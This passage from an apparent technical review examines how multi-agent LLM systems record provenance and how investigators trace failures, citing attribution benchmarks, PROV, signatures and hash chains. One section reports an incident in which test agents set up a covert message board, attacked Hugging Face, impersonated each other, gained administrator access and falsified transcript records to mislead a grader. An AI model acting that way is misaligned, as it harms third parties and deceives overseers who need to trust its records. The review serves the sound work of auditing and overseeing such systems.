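An investigator who wants to know why the report claims that revenue "more than doubled" has to work backwards from that sentence. How far they get depends on what records the system kept.

### The revenue example in reverse

With read-only artifacts, the label on the writer's sentence names artifact 3, which contains the 110% growth rate. The label on artifact 3 names artifacts 1 and 2. The investigator opens these, finds $2.0 million and $4.2 million, and gets 110% again, so the analyst's arithmetic was right. Both figures are supposed to come from the accounts, but the accounts list this year's revenue as $2.4 million. The error therefore began in artifact 2, which the searcher wrote at step 1.

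In the shared store, the labels lead from the sentence to the growth rate and then to the two revenue entries. These now read $2.0 million and $2.4 million, and both match the accounts. When the investigator repeats the calculation, the result is 20%, not the stored growth rate. The analyst had calculated that rate correctly from revenue data that was wrong at the time. The checker later overwrote the wrong data without updating the rate, so the analyst now appears to have made the mistake.

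A careful investigator might notice that the checker wrote $2.4 million at step 4, two steps after the analyst's calculation, and conclude that the analyst must have used an earlier value. Assuming the analyst calculated correctly, the investigator could even work out that this value was $4.2 million, because no other value would produce 110%. If the conclusion were a judgment such as "the firm is expanding too fast", there would be no calculation to reverse.

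The read-only version helps the investigator because the old value survives, and a store that uses supersession would also have kept it.

### Write logs and read logs

A write log records every change to a store, with the time, the author, and the old and new values. Like the append-only log described earlier, it would show that $4.2 million was the current figure when the analyst posted its result. Because the four components take turns, the investigator could safely conclude that the analyst had used that figure.

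That conclusion is less safe when components work in parallel, because the analyst may have used an outdated figure. If the checker corrected the figure while the analyst was still calculating, the write log would show $2.4 million as the current figure when the analyst posted 110%, and the analyst would again appear to have miscalculated. The investigator also needs a read log, which records what each component read, which version it read, and when. For a language model, the fullest read log is a copy of everything in the context window at each call.

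Read logs also shorten the search. If components wrote to the store twelve times before the analyst posted a conclusion, and nobody logged what the analyst read, any of the twelve entries could be the source of an error. A derivation graph might show that the analyst opened only three of them. The other nine could then have contributed to the error only if one of those three was derived from them.

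A read log helps trace a wrong conclusion only if components read selectively. In LbMAS, the blackboard system described earlier, the software gives each component the whole blackboard, so a read log would list all twelve entries every time. Read-only artifacts have the same problem if every component opens every file. Reading everything does, however, make a component less likely to miss something.

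### Why a recorded input may not have mattered

Even a complete read log, like a derivation graph, shows only what information a component had available. If the analyst used a figure it had learned in training instead of the searcher's, the log would still list $4.2 million as an input and would not show the figure the analyst used.

*AECG* (2026) addresses this problem in systems whose components receive reusable written instructions, called skills. It uses models to investigate failures, and their prompt includes the warning that "an applied skill is not proof that the agent followed it". The models may attribute a failure to a skill only if a specific clause in the skill matches something the component did and that action contributed to the failure. They must also consider other explanations, such as a broken tool or a bad search result.

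A component can also use a correct input wrongly. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two U.S. presidential birthplaces farthest apart. A later component misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. A derivation graph would lead an investigator back to the program's correct result, but the investigator would have to compare that result with what the later component wrote to find the error.

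*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording what influenced a conclusion separately from what supports it. In the revenue example, the searcher's $4.2 million influenced the growth rate, but the accounts support a rate of only 20%. Finding the cause of the error requires the record of influence. Readers deciding whether to believe the report need the record of support.

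### Rerunning a step with one input changed

The most direct way to test whether an input influenced a step is to change that input, keep everything else the same and run the step again. The investigator could give the analyst $2.4 million instead of $4.2 million. If the growth rate falls from 110% to 20%, the figure mattered, but if it doesn't change, the analyst probably got its answer elsewhere. When the agents share an editable store rather than read-only artifacts, the investigator first has to reconstruct what the analyst read, which may take both logs.

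Random sampling complicates the test. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the investigator has to run the step several times with each version of the input and compare how often the error occurs. A few runs may be enough for simple arithmetic, but other effects are harder to detect. Suppose the writer omits a warning in 60% of runs with one input and 40% with another. With ten runs of each, the standard error of the difference is

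√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 10) ≈ 0.22,

which is larger than the difference of 0.20. With 100 runs of each, it falls to about 0.07, but the investigator has then used 200 runs to test one input to one step.

Chance matters even more when the investigator corrects a step and reruns the system from there, because a system that failed once may succeed the next time without any correction. If 10% of reruns succeed by luck and the investigator corrects five harmless steps in turn, the probability that at least one looks like the cause is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Replaying stored model replies, as Nakajima's system does, removes the randomness before the corrected step but not after it.

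Some failures have no single cause. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions, and argues that in such cases only the whole set of components can be responsible. The earlier example of the firm that sold a division is nearly such a case. A rerun with a different revenue figure would correct the growth rate and so identify the searcher as the cause, even though the searcher's figure was accurate.

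### Who&When

Several benchmarks measure how well language models can trace a failure to the step that caused it. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early one, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failures. Some come from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team of components for each task, and the rest from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team. The CaptainAgent runs average nine steps and the Magentic-One runs average 29.

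Each failure has a label that names the responsible component and the decisive step. This is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged. The benchmark tests three ways of using a model to find it:

- **All at once:** the model receives the whole record and names a component and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model receives the record one step at a time and judges whether each step is the decisive error.
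- **Binary search:** the model chooses which half of the record contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

In the original results that Chen and colleagues cite for comparison, accuracy ranges from 51.1% to 54.3% for naming the component, but only from 12.5% to 13.5% for naming the step. The component is easier to guess because a run has fewer components than steps.

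Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on Who&When. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on the CaptainAgent runs, at 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best on the longer Magentic-One runs, at 39.3%. Claude Opus 5 named the right component in 82.1% of the Magentic-One runs but the right step in only 35.7%. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 CaptainAgent runs and 28 Magentic-One runs, so a single Magentic-One run would change a model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

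A record may contain the answer even when a model scores low at finding it. Zheng and colleagues also trained probes on the internal state of small models while the models read the records. On the CaptainAgent runs, Qwen 7B named the right step at most 14.3% of the time when asked, but a probe of its internal state found it 47.6% of the time. The probes learned from labeled failures, however, so they may partly have learned where in a run errors tend to occur.

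### AgenTracer

People have to read long records to label failures, which limits the size of benchmarks like Who&When. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automated the labeling and produced more than 2,000 labeled failures from six systems.

Two methods identified the step that caused a failure. For a run that had failed, a model given the right answer proposed a correction to the first step, and the software reran everything after it. If the system still failed, the software restored the original step and repeated the process with the next one. The first step whose correction led to success was labeled as the cause. For a run that had succeeded, the software corrupted one step and continued from there. If the system then failed, the corrupted step was labeled as the cause.

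The second method gives more reliable labels because the researchers know which step they damaged. In the published algorithm, the first method reruns the system only once per step, so a harmless early step could be labeled as the cause if the rerun succeeds by luck. The model that proposes corrections could also reveal too much of the answer, although it is instructed to fix only the local error.

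The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on these failures. When it wasn't shown the correct answer to the task, its step accuracy on Who&When rose from 3.5% to 20.7% on the Magentic-One runs and from 5.6% to 37.3% on the automatically assembled teams. The much larger Claude Sonnet 4 had similar scores of 19.0% and 38.8%.

One of their examples resembles the revenue case. A system had to find the region where a company sold the most infant formula in the first quarter of 2024. At step 2, a component retrieved a file with the wrong date, but the evidence appeared only at step 11. The untrained Qwen3-8B attributed the failure to a programming error at step 6, while the trained version identified step 2. Zhang and colleagues also gave the trained model's explanations to three systems to use in their next attempts, and performance rose by between 4.8% and 14.2%.

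### The value of recorded inputs

The records in Who&When contain what components wrote but not the full text they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of Who&When's failures from such records. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and the programming system SWE-Agent. Its records include the complete input to each step, which makes them read logs. They also describe the components and how the system is organized.

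They then removed parts of the record and had the same kind of investigator, a model that could look up individual steps, try again:

| What the investigator could see | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

This is the most direct evidence here for read logs. The systems and failures were identical in every row, and only what the investigator could read differed. The investigator also had the correct answer to the task, which a developer may not have.

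Being able to rerun the systems raised step accuracy further, but only from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means about seven more failures were traced to the right step. Early errors were especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of a run and 52% for errors in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that early planning errors may become visible only when a later step fails.

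TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently. If a later component is supposed to catch an error and misses it, that component is blamed instead. In the revenue example, the searcher is to blame under Who&When's definition. Under TraceElephant's, the checker could be to blame if its job included making sure the report was right, because it corrected the figure but left the sentence. People also disagree about such cases. Before the annotators discussed their labels, their agreement was 0.72 for components and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

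Other benchmarks require models to give more than a step number. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also has models explain why the step caused the failure and what the component should have done instead. A second model then compares these explanations with human judgments.

### Tracing links and checking how components used them

A record may contain everything an investigator needs and still be hard to use. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one model turned the record into a graph of influences and another explored the graph, checking its claims against the original log. On the CaptainAgent runs in Who&When, this raised step accuracy from 46.4% to 55.2% with the same underlying model. The graph added no evidence, so the gain came from reorganizing the record.

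Guo and colleagues measured separately how much it helps to know the links between steps and how much it helps to check them. Their method, BLADE, first estimates which earlier steps each step depended on. It then checks the most likely links and judges whether the receiving component used the information faithfully, passed on an existing error, repaired one or introduced a new one. Finally, a model uses these judgments and the full record to identify the decisive step, though it may overrule the judgments.

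They tested this on natural failures from Who&When and on failures from *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark built by replaying a successful run exactly up to a chosen point and then planting an error. The table gives step accuracy.

| Failures | Record only | With links | With links and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, natural | 24.1% | 27.6% | 31.0% |
| CaptainAgent, natural | 50.0% | 51.6% | 54.0% |
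| Magentic-One, planted | 78.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| DyLAN (components that debate), planted | 52.6% | 53.9% | 56.6% |

The links alone helped a little in three cases and hurt slightly in one, while the checks added 2.4 to 3.4 points every time. This fits the example of the presidents' birthplaces, where following the link leads to a correct source. But BLADE has to infer its links from the text. A system that recorded exactly what each component opened would have more reliable links, which might help more.

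### Whether any benchmark compares designs

Each of these benchmarks uses existing systems as they are. None varies only how a system's components share information while keeping the components, tasks and errors the same.

On planted errors, BLADE named the right step in 65.4% of runs for MetaGPT, whose components exchange documents, and in 56.6% for DyLAN, whose components debate. The gap may not come from how the components share information, because the systems also differ in their tasks, their errors and the length of their runs. The kind of error can make a large difference, since BLADE found 80.9% of the planted errors in Magentic-One but only 31.0% of the natural ones. In TraceElephant, the investigator with the full record had a step accuracy of about 30% for all three systems, despite their different designs.

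Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 benchmarks and datasets and found that none evaluated the complete chain of provenance from a system's sources to its conclusion.

### Whether artifacts hide what messages would show

Without a controlled comparison, the case for artifacts rests partly on the argument that they are easier to trace. *Coordination Without Communication*, a blog post about a system whose components never send each other messages, argues that they are harder to trace. An investigator can see from messages that one component sent a request and another replied, but artifacts may show only that one component changed a ledger and another later acted. The second component might have been responding to that change, to a different one or to an old copy of the ledger.

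The uncertainty arises because components in that system can modify the ledger, and nobody knows which version a component read. Making artifacts read-only and logging each read would remove it. But the objection is partly right, because a request often explains what prompted a component to act, and a list of opened files doesn't.

A component may also act because something is missing. In the post, the planner adds tasks when it finds the queue empty. The investigator then has no artifact to open, so the read log would have to include searches that found nothing.

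Messages can also hide causes, because the sender may leave out relevant information. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) planted 73 contradictions in collections of business documents, such as two different revenue figures for the same year. When a lead component had to delegate all the reading, its helpers together found both conflicting claims in 68.7% of cases, but they reported both to the lead in only about a third of those cases. An investigator who had only the messages would often see one plausible claim and no sign of a conflict. The researchers could locate the loss because they had also recorded what each helper read.

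### An experiment that could settle the question

The study of planted contradictions followed each figure from the documents to the final report, but it measured whether the system detected the conflict, not whether an investigator could find the cause of an error. To test traceability, researchers would plant the same errors in the same tasks under each design, then measure how often investigators identified the right component and step and how long they took.

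To learn which property matters, researchers would have to change one at a time. They could first compare read-only artifacts with an editable store while every component reads the same text. They could then restrict what each component may read, and finally replace the text with internal model state. They should test each version with no logs, with only a write log, and with both write and read logs. Otherwise, a design might do well only because it had better logs.

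Some of the errors in the experiment should be corrected later in the run, as in the revenue example, because overwriting destroys evidence only when it replaces the mistake. Planted errors must not be recognizable as planted. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs from *Who&When Pro*, Guo and colleagues found that the planted step was the only one that didn't match the orchestrator's own log, so they removed that log before testing. The experiment should also include natural failures, because these were much harder for BLADE.

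A study comparing designs would have to be larger than Who&When. To reliably detect a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60%, researchers would need nearly 400 failures per design, or fewer if they compared the same errors across designs. Since an error that causes a failure under one design might be repaired under another, they should report how many errors caused failures under each design and compare accuracy on those that caused failures under all of them.

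Investigators should also state how confident they are, because a design that leads them to confidently blame the wrong component is worse than one that leaves them unsure. The most useful comparison would be between read-only artifacts and an editable store with both logs. If investigators did equally well with each, developers could let components edit one another's entries without making failures harder to trace, as long as they kept both logs.

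## Can the record of where a claim came from be trusted?

The investigator who traced the revenue error trusted every label. The label on artifact 2 named the searcher as the author and the accounts as the source. If the writer had invented the figure and put the searcher's name on it, the investigator would have wrongly blamed the searcher. Even the accurate label could mislead a reader, because the accounts it named didn't contain the $4.2 million figure.

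### What a provenance record contains

PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, is a general model for records of origin. It describes the past in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a document or a figure. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organization or a program. In the revenue example, the components and the company that runs the system are all agents in this sense.

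Relations connect the three. The record for this year's revenue figure could look like this:

| Relation | Record for the revenue figure |
|---|---|
| Usage | Step 1 used the firm's accounts |
| Generation | Step 1 produced artifact 2, "$4.2 million" |
| Association | The searcher carried out step 1 |
| Attribution | Artifact 2 is the searcher's work |
| Derivation | Artifact 2 comes from the accounts |
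| Revision | Artifact 5, "$2.4 million", is a new version of artifact 2 |

A full record would add details such as when step 1 began and ended, which edition of the accounts the searcher opened, and which page it read.

An entity in PROV has fixed features, so $4.2 million and $2.4 million are two entities even if they were held in the same entry in a store. Read-only artifacts already fit this model because each has its own identifier. A store that lets components overwrite entries has to create a new identifier at every change to fit the model.

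PROV describes how things came about, not whether they are true. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, one item is derived from another if its content is a transformation of the other's, whether or not the transformation is correct. The searcher's misreading therefore counts as a derivation from the accounts. They add two relations that PROV lacks, support and contradiction, which somebody has to judge by comparing the contents of two items. With these, the record could show both that artifact 2 was derived from the accounts and that the accounts contradict it.

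### Two formats for systems built on language models

PROV-AGENT (2025) adapts PROV to systems of this kind. According to Wang and colleagues, it covers prompts, responses, decisions and tool use, along with the surrounding workflow. This detail could change which step an error is traced to. Suppose the searcher had used a tool to extract text from a scan of the accounts, and the tool had returned $4.2 million. If the record linked the searcher's artifact directly to the accounts, the error would appear to be the searcher's. Including the tool's output would show that the searcher had copied the figure correctly.

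Agent Trace covers a narrower case, the origin of computer code. Cognition, one of the companies that back the format, describes it in the post *Agent Trace* (2026) as an open specification for recording AI contributions alongside human ones. The version-tracking tool Git stores which lines changed. Cognition attributes this to the habits of 2005, when developers emailed each other changes and kept them as small as possible. Agent Trace links each change to particular lines and to the conversation that produced them.

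The format stores a link to that conversation instead of a copy. Cognition argues that copying prompts into the code would soon bury it, and that a link keeps personal information out of the trace. But if whoever hosts the conversation deletes it, the origin is lost, and a link alone doesn't show whether somebody has edited the conversation since the link was made. An investigator who reaches the conversation still has to search it for the input that mattered. Cognition also expects components to work better when they can look up the history of a piece of code, but it reports no test of this.

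### Who or what makes the record

Two records in the same format can deserve different amounts of trust. Wang and colleagues distinguish between relations that software logs as they happen, relations that a person or model infers later, and relations that a component declares about its own work.

In the revenue example, the program that coordinates the components can log that the analyst opened artifacts 1 and 2. Whether the growth rate depended on artifact 2 must be inferred, and testing that inference requires a rerun with a different figure. If the analyst writes "source: artifacts 1 and 2", that is only a declaration. Wang and colleagues consider declarations the weakest evidence, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a memory it never mentions. They are equally cautious about a model's written reasoning, which is also model output and not an observation of how the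 model reached its answer.

Even a log of every token couldn't settle such questions. For a system that outsiders will audit, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun steps and on a procedure for people to judge whether sources support claims.

### How a summary loses its sources

Suppose a component condenses a firm's accounts, its press release and a newspaper article into a note for later reports. The note reads "The firm grew strongly, with revenue of $4.2 million", and its label lists all three documents. The label doesn't show an investigator which document the figure came from, or whether "strongly" reflects the accounts or the firm's publicity. If the newspaper took its figure from the press release, the label also makes one source look like two. Another component might later merge ten such notes, and the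 label on the result could list thirty documents, or none.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that keep information between tasks, treats this loss as a tradeoff for compact memory. A summary can drop the attributions that an audit would need and still score well on recall tests, because those tests check only whether the right content comes back. The survey covers 435 works and is presented as a map of the field, not a complete count. Of these works, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 88 with auditing how a system used it, and only 27 with undoing decisions that a bad entry caused.

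Ding and colleagues propose that a component merging information may shorten the content but must keep enough information about its origin for someone to verify, attribute and later revise the result. For the note about the firm, this would mean giving a source for each claim instead of one list for the whole note. If the note attributed the revenue figure to the accounts and "grew strongly" to the press release, a reader could check the figure and discount the claim of strong growth.

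Wang and colleagues also want each entry in the record labeled as a raw observation, a fact extracted from a document, an inference or a revision. All seven memory systems they rated supported writing and retrieval at least in part, but none fully supported handling conflicts between entries or verifying an entry against its evidence. Software can't easily restore lost links to sources by searching for matching text, because a summary usually rewords its sources.

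Making the note read-only would preserve it with its sources already mixed together. Keeping the three original documents helps investigators more, because they can search those documents for the figure. The loss is therefore worst when a summary replaces its sources in the store, whether or not anyone can edit the summary afterwards.

### Four separate questions about a record

Trusting a record can mean believing that it is complete, that it names the real author, that nobody has altered it, or that the source supports the claim. The usual technical protections address only some of these.

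Read-only storage stops components from changing an item, but an administrator can still change it. It also doesn't verify the author's name if components can fill in that name themselves.

A digital signature helps establish who wrote an artifact. The searcher signs artifact 2 with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this exact text. But if the writer can read the searcher's private key, it can sign as the searcher. This can happen when one machine runs all the components, so the keys need their own protection.

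Chained hashes protect a whole sequence of items. A hash function H turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and in practice nobody can find a second text that gives the same string. Let e₁ to e₅ be the five items in the revenue example, in order. The software computes

h₁ = H(e₁), and then hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ) for each later item.

Every hash depends on all the items up to that point. If somebody changes e₂ from $4.2 million to $2.4 million and an auditor recomputes the chain, the results will differ from the original h₂, h₃, h₄ and h₅.

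The auditor needs a trustworthy copy of h₅ to make this comparison. Somebody who controls the whole log can change e₂, recompute every later hash and present a chain that looks consistent. An auditor who received h₅ at the end of the run would detect the change, but one who received only h₃ couldn't tell whether somebody had removed the last two items.

| Question | Read-only storage | Signatures | Chained hashes |
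|---|---|---|---|
| Is the record complete? | No answer, since an item that nobody stored leaves no gap | No answer, since somebody can withhold a signed item | Reveal the removal of a logged item, but not events that nobody logged |
| Is the named author the real one? | No answer | Yes, if only the author can use the key | No answer |
| Has anybody altered it? | Blocks changes by components, but not by an administrator | Reveal changes to a signed item | Reveal changes, removals and reordering, if an outsider has the latest hash |
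| Does the source support the claim? | No answer | No answer | No answer |

Wang and colleagues found no mention of signatures or other protection against tampering in the descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed, including PROV-AGENT. Whoever runs such a system could edit, shorten or reorder its log afterwards. This matters little to developers debugging their own system, but an outside auditor has to trust that nobody has altered the log.

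Protection against tampering can also conflict with privacy, because an auditor may need to see confidential contents to check them. Wang and colleagues suggest protecting only the structure of the log, meaning which items exist, how they connect and in what order. That could be enough to detect deletion and reordering without disclosing the items' contents. It would not help an auditor who needs contents that the operator has removed for privacy reasons.

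No technique in the table can detect the searcher's mistake. Artifact 2 could have a valid signature and belong to an unbroken chain and still be a misreading. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the artifact with the accounts. Wang and colleagues point out that a cited source may be relevant to a claim without supporting it. They also regard support as a judgment, so assessors should say how much evidence they require and report how often they agree with one another.

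It is hard to test whether a log is complete because missing entries leave nothing to inspect. Wang and colleagues suggest running a system inside test software that logs everything, then comparing that log with the system's own. An investigator can also look for contradictions within a log, such as a component using an entry after it was marked invalid. For a run that has already finished, having records from two different pieces of software helps because comparing them can reveal gaps in either one.

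### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Investigators relied on two such records after July 2026, when components that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) mainly examines the week from July 7 to July 13. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

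OpenAI had started tens of thousands of components on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and meant each to work alone. But they all installed software through the same internal repository, which didn't isolate its users, and some discovered they could leave messages there. From July 8 to July 13, about 1,200 components used this unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

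The first record was a copy OpenAI made of the board on July 20. It contained about 1.2 million entries with the prefix that components used for messages. Most were fragments of files, because components split each file across hundreds or thousands of entries. From these entries the investigators identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. They estimate that the entries they couldn't classify contain a few thousand more, for a total above 70,000.

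The second record consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one component's actions and written reasoning. To estimate how much of the board's activity they covered, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that produced each one. They concluded that the components in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. For a share near 95%, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Most transcripts were missing a small part of their component's activity, so the investigators believe the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of the relevant activity.

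The investigators could not have drawn this conclusion from the first transcripts they received. OpenAI had selected those, about 285 in all, by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators noted gaps, OpenAI provided an overlapping set of 1,196, selected by searching for contact with the board. A record assembled to explain an attack tends to leave out components that used the board for other purposes.

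The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed the missing times and warn that they may contain small errors. Without the reconstructed times, it would have been hard to tell which component discovered something and which ones read about it afterwards.

### Authors and alterations on the board

Readers couldn't tell from the board alone who had written a message, because components chose their own names and could post under any name. On July 13, one component reported that it had mixed up two names, posted as another component and triggered an unwanted response. Some components then began signing their messages. Each posted a public key with its name so others could check whether later messages came from the holder of the matching private key.

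By the end of that day, at least 19 components had posted keys, and 429 of the messages on the board were signed, less than 1% of the total. The scheme could link a message to the component that had first claimed a name, but it couldn't show that the component had any right to that name. Wijk and colleagues also found a component that seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

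Even the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, first took the name "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the components' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it referred to a component.

Components sometimes tried to edit or delete messages on the board. The investigators didn't see any attempt succeed, and they think it unlikely that such changes materially affected their copy, though they can't rule it out. Components had a stronger motive to tamper with their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed an automated grader would read them. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of tool use, and all the cases the investigators found were small tests.

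Engadget's *OpenAI's agents reportedly shared exploits with each other through a messaging board* covers a talk by two OpenAI employees. It says that components accidentally deleted one another's work, suspected one another of being impostors and proposed signing their posts. The article doesn't clearly date these events, and the same repository had an earlier board. The impostors and signatures resemble what Wijk and colleagues found on the later board, but the deletions may have happened on the earlier one. The reports of deletion therefore don't contradict the finding that no deletion succeeded, because that finding covers only the later board.

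The two accounts also differ on how the earlier board ended. Engadget reports that OpenAI shut it down on July 4, when it held hundreds of thousands of messages. Wijk and colleagues describe an outage that day and a switch to a fresh copy of the repository on July 6. OpenAI attests that the switch erased all the messages. If both accounts are right, the largest loss of records came from OpenAI's repair, not from any component.

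### Reading a record of that size

The investigators could read only a small part of the material themselves. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, and the model produced well over a thousand pages. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the component whose transcript it was reading. The same model powered about 5% of the components involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case of the model lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have detected one.

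Even a complete and unaltered record would still have had this weakness, because people have to interpret it. The messages were text that people could in principle read, but the components wrote in strings of abbreviations that made little sense without the surrounding messages. Whether people can understand a record therefore depends on more than whether the system passes text or internal model state.

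The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the evidence. They couldn't search its systems directly or run the main model involved. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. If OpenAI had given an outsider a hash of each log while the tests were running, the investigators could have checked that nobody had altered the logs since. They would still have needed their sample of messages to look for transcripts that OpenAI hadn't supplied.

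### Lessons for shared stores

The investigators could identify most authors on the board, even though writing to it was unrestricted, because the messages survived and separate software had recorded what each component did. A developer who lets many components write to one store can also make authors identifiable by keeping full transcripts outside it, where the components can't reach them.

The board also shows that a rule on writing achieves little if nothing enforces it. Components used words such as "owner" and "HOLD" to reserve shared files and tasks, and often respected these reservations. But one component found that someone had changed a shared repository it had put on hold, and it could not tell whether the change was careless or malicious. Another announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when none did. Squad's developers had moved some rules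 from prompts into program code for a similar reason.

The incident is weak evidence of how often components would impersonate one another or try to delete messages in a store that developers set up deliberately. Many of these components had impossible tasks, were looking for ways to cheat and had improvised the board in software meant for something else. Components in an ordinary research system may have no comparable motive to falsify a record. Developers can also have the software attach the sender's name to every message, as the bus in *BusMA* does, which makes confusion over names less likely.

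Nobody ran the same components with read-only artifacts, so the case doesn't show whether read-only artifacts would have left a better record. Making the artifacts read-only might not have protected them if they were stored in the same repository, because components had gained administrator access to it by July 13, and an administrator can usually change files that other users can't.

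## Which design spreads errors further, and which corrects them sooner?

Even when records are trustworthy, the searcher's $4.2 million figure can mislead other components. The damage depends on how many components read the figure, how many accept it, and how soon a correction reaches them. Whether components can overwrite the figure is a separate question, but many comparisons vary read and write access together.

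### How far one error travels

Suppose an error passes along a chain of components, and each handoff has a probability of 0.3 of catching it. If the handoffs are independent, the error survives four of them with probability

0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24.

Independence here means that a component is no worse at catching errors that earlier components missed. This is doubtful if all the components run on the same model, because they probably miss the same errors. In the extreme case, every component catches the same 30% of errors, so an error that passes the first handoff passes them all, and the probability that an error survives is 0.7. The analyst in the revenue example may be even less likely to catch the error, since it has no accounts to check the figure against.

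Suppose eight components read one false entry, and each accepts it with probability 0.7. On average, 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 of them accept it. This average is the same whether the entry is a read-only artifact or an item in shared mutable memory, and it holds even if the components' decisions aren't independent.

The chance that at least one of the eight readers rejects the entry depends on how independent their judgments are. It is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, if they judge independently, but only 30% if they share all their blind spots. Giving more components access therefore misleads more of them, but can also raise the chance that one notices the error.

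*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) shows that being able to read each other's entries can be enough for components to coordinate. In the experiment, four components used a scratch store that nobody had described as shared. They reached their joint goal in 49 of 50 runs in one set and 47 of 50 in another, but never when they had private stores with the same interface. In 98% of the runs where a listing showed one component's entry to another, a component went on to read such an entry. The components in the Hugging Face incident also found a channel that nobody had meant them to use. The entries in the experiment were useful results, but false ones could spread the same way.

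### What overwriting adds

In the revenue example, overwriting corrected a wrong figure, but it can also introduce an error. If the writer changed a correct $2.4 million to $4.2 million to suit its sentence, every later reader of the store would get the wrong figure with no notice that it had changed.

Repeated editing can improve a store or damage it. Suppose each edit spoils a correct entry with probability 0.02 and repairs a wrong one with probability 0.3, and these probabilities never change. In the long run, the share of wrong entries, w, settles where damage and repair balance:

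0.02 × (1 − w) = 0.3 × w, so w = 0.02 / 0.32 ≈ 6%.

If each edit spoils a correct entry with probability 0.1 and repairs a wrong one with probability 0.05, about 67% of entries will be wrong in the long run. Erasing old values probably makes repairs rarer, because components can no longer look up an entry's earlier value.

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) comes closest to testing overwriting by itself. Four components made 40 contributions in each trial. When each component replaced whatever was there, 10 of the 40 survived. When Khan's software instead rejected any change based on an outdated version, so that the component had to reread the entry and redo its work, all 40 survived. The software can also reject a change if another entry that the component read has since been updated, which protects against stale reads much as the tags in Hearsay-II did.

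Version checks preserved every contribution, including those that contradicted each other. In 180 trials where all the components wrote to the same text, a judging model found contradictions in 85.6% of results without version checks and in every result with them. When each component wrote its own entry, all results were coherent with or without the checks. Lost updates had therefore removed some contradictions, along with three quarters of the work. A text without contradictions can still be false, and Khan has not compared the judging model's verdicts on coherence with human ones.

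*PatchBoard* (2026) also compares rules for writing to a shared memory. Its system, in which software validates each change before applying it, solved more tasks than a plain blackboard or one with structured entries. However, the system also limits what each component reads. Removing that limit reduced success about as much as removing the required format for changes, so the advantage over the blackboards may come partly from each component reading less.

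### Error cascades

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modeled how one false statement spreads when components reuse each other's output over several rounds. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that component i relies on the statement in round t. In the next round,

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))].

The product runs over the components whose output i reads. β is the probability that a misled source convinces a reader in one round, and δ is the probability that a component that has accepted the statement drops it. By assumption, each source has an independent chance of convincing the reader. If β = 0.4, three misled sources would convince a reader with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

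While few components accept the statement, it spreads if βρ > δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the table of who reads whom, a measure of how densely the components are connected. If all eight components read one another, ρ is 7, and with δ = 0.3 the statement spreads whenever β exceeds about 0.043. In a chain without loops, ρ is zero. An error can still reach the end, but the components don't keep reinforcing it.

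This condition does not involve overwriting. ρ can be nonzero even when artifacts are read-only and their derivation graph has no loops, because two components can read each other's new artifacts round after round and keep reinforcing each other's claims.

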